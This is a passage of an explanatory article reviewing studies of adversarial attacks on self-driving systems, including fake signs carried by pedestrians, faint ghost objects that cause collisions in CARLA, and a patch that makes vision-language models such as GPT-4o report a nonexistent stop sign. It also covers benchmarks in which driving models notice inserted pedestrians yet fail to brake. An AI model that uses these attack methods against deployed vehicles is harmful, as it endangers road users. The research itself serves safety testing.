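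The car stopped when the picture replaced the face of a real stop sign, but on one pedestrian's T-shirt the picture was too small and failed in all ten runs. Splitting a larger picture between two pedestrians who stood still also failed. When the two walked at roughly the car's speed, which kept the picture in view, the car came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs. If that setting also had ten runs, the true rate could be between about 20% and 80%. The attack worked only when the car was moving slowly, and it was tested on only one agent in a simulator. But the difference between standing and walking pedestrians supports the idea that a fake object has to persist before it affects the driving, even in a system without a separate tracker.

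Fake objects can cause collisions as well as needless braking. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) added faint ghost objects to the camera images of two CARLA agents, changing no pixel by more than 8 brightness steps out of 255. Both agents also had lidar, which the attack did not alter. Without an attack, one of the agents, Transfuser, finished a 1,130-metre route with no collisions. In the six attacked runs, it had between one and seven collisions, and its driving score fell from 100 to between 1 and 60.

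The other agent, Interfuser, has a separate safety controller and had at most one collision per run. Without an attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It finished the route in every attacked run, so the ghost objects evidently didn't make it more hesitant. Sahu and colleagues tested a single route in a simulator with some randomness, and the results are irregular. At the lower strength, altering every fourth image worsened Transfuser's driving more than altering every image. One collision with a vehicle cuts the score by 40%, so small differences between runs can change it a lot.

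Some newer driving models build on vision-language models, which process images and text together. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) optimised a patch covering about 1% of a street photograph so that general-purpose models of this kind would describe a stop sign that wasn't there. The search adjusted the patch so that several freely available image networks would produce internal features similar to those for a picture with a stop sign. On 992 nuScenes images, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with GPT-4o and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. When asked what the car should do next, GPT-4o chose to brake because of the false sign in 37.4% of cases.

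With printed patches, the attack worked in only one to three of ten real scenes, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues left out models specialised for driving, and none of the models they tested was controlling a car. Newer models have since replaced those tested. The study is stronger evidence that the technique can carry over to vision-language models than that it would stop a vehicle.

Even a convincing fake pedestrian may leave a specialised driving model's plan almost unchanged. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) digitally inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera recordings, at a point the car would reach in half a second to two seconds. This was a safety test rather than an attack. An ordinary detector found the fake objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. They tested four models built on vision-language models and two built on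 video generators.

For each scene, the researchers compared the path a model planned with the object present and the path it planned without it:

ΔP = P(path planned with the object) − P(path planned without it)

P is the share of paths that are safe in the edited scene, so ΔP measures how much the model's reaction helps. For a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, four of the six models improved by about 2 percentage points or less. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, improving by 36 points on recordings like those it had trained on, but 62% of its paths were still unsafe. The two Alpamayo models often mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning but then failed to react.

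The failure also occurs when a model replans continuously, not just in single predictions. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model that kept replanning as it approached an inserted vehicle in 24 reconstructed scenes. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five.

An attacker who wants such a model to brake may therefore fail even with a perfect fake. This is not a useful protection, because the same model may also drive into a real pedestrian. Theodoridis and colleagues found that brief extra training on the edited scenes taught one model, ReCogDrive, to brake hard, including in fully real scenes, with almost no effect on its normal driving.

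That training uses pasted pedestrians as examples of when to brake, much as ground-truth sampling uses pasted cars as examples of what to detect. It may well make it easier to stop the model with a fake pedestrian, although the experiment didn't include an attack. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulator benchmark, already has a test for this side effect. It puts pictures of a walking child or a red light on advertisements and bus stops, where the car should ignore them.
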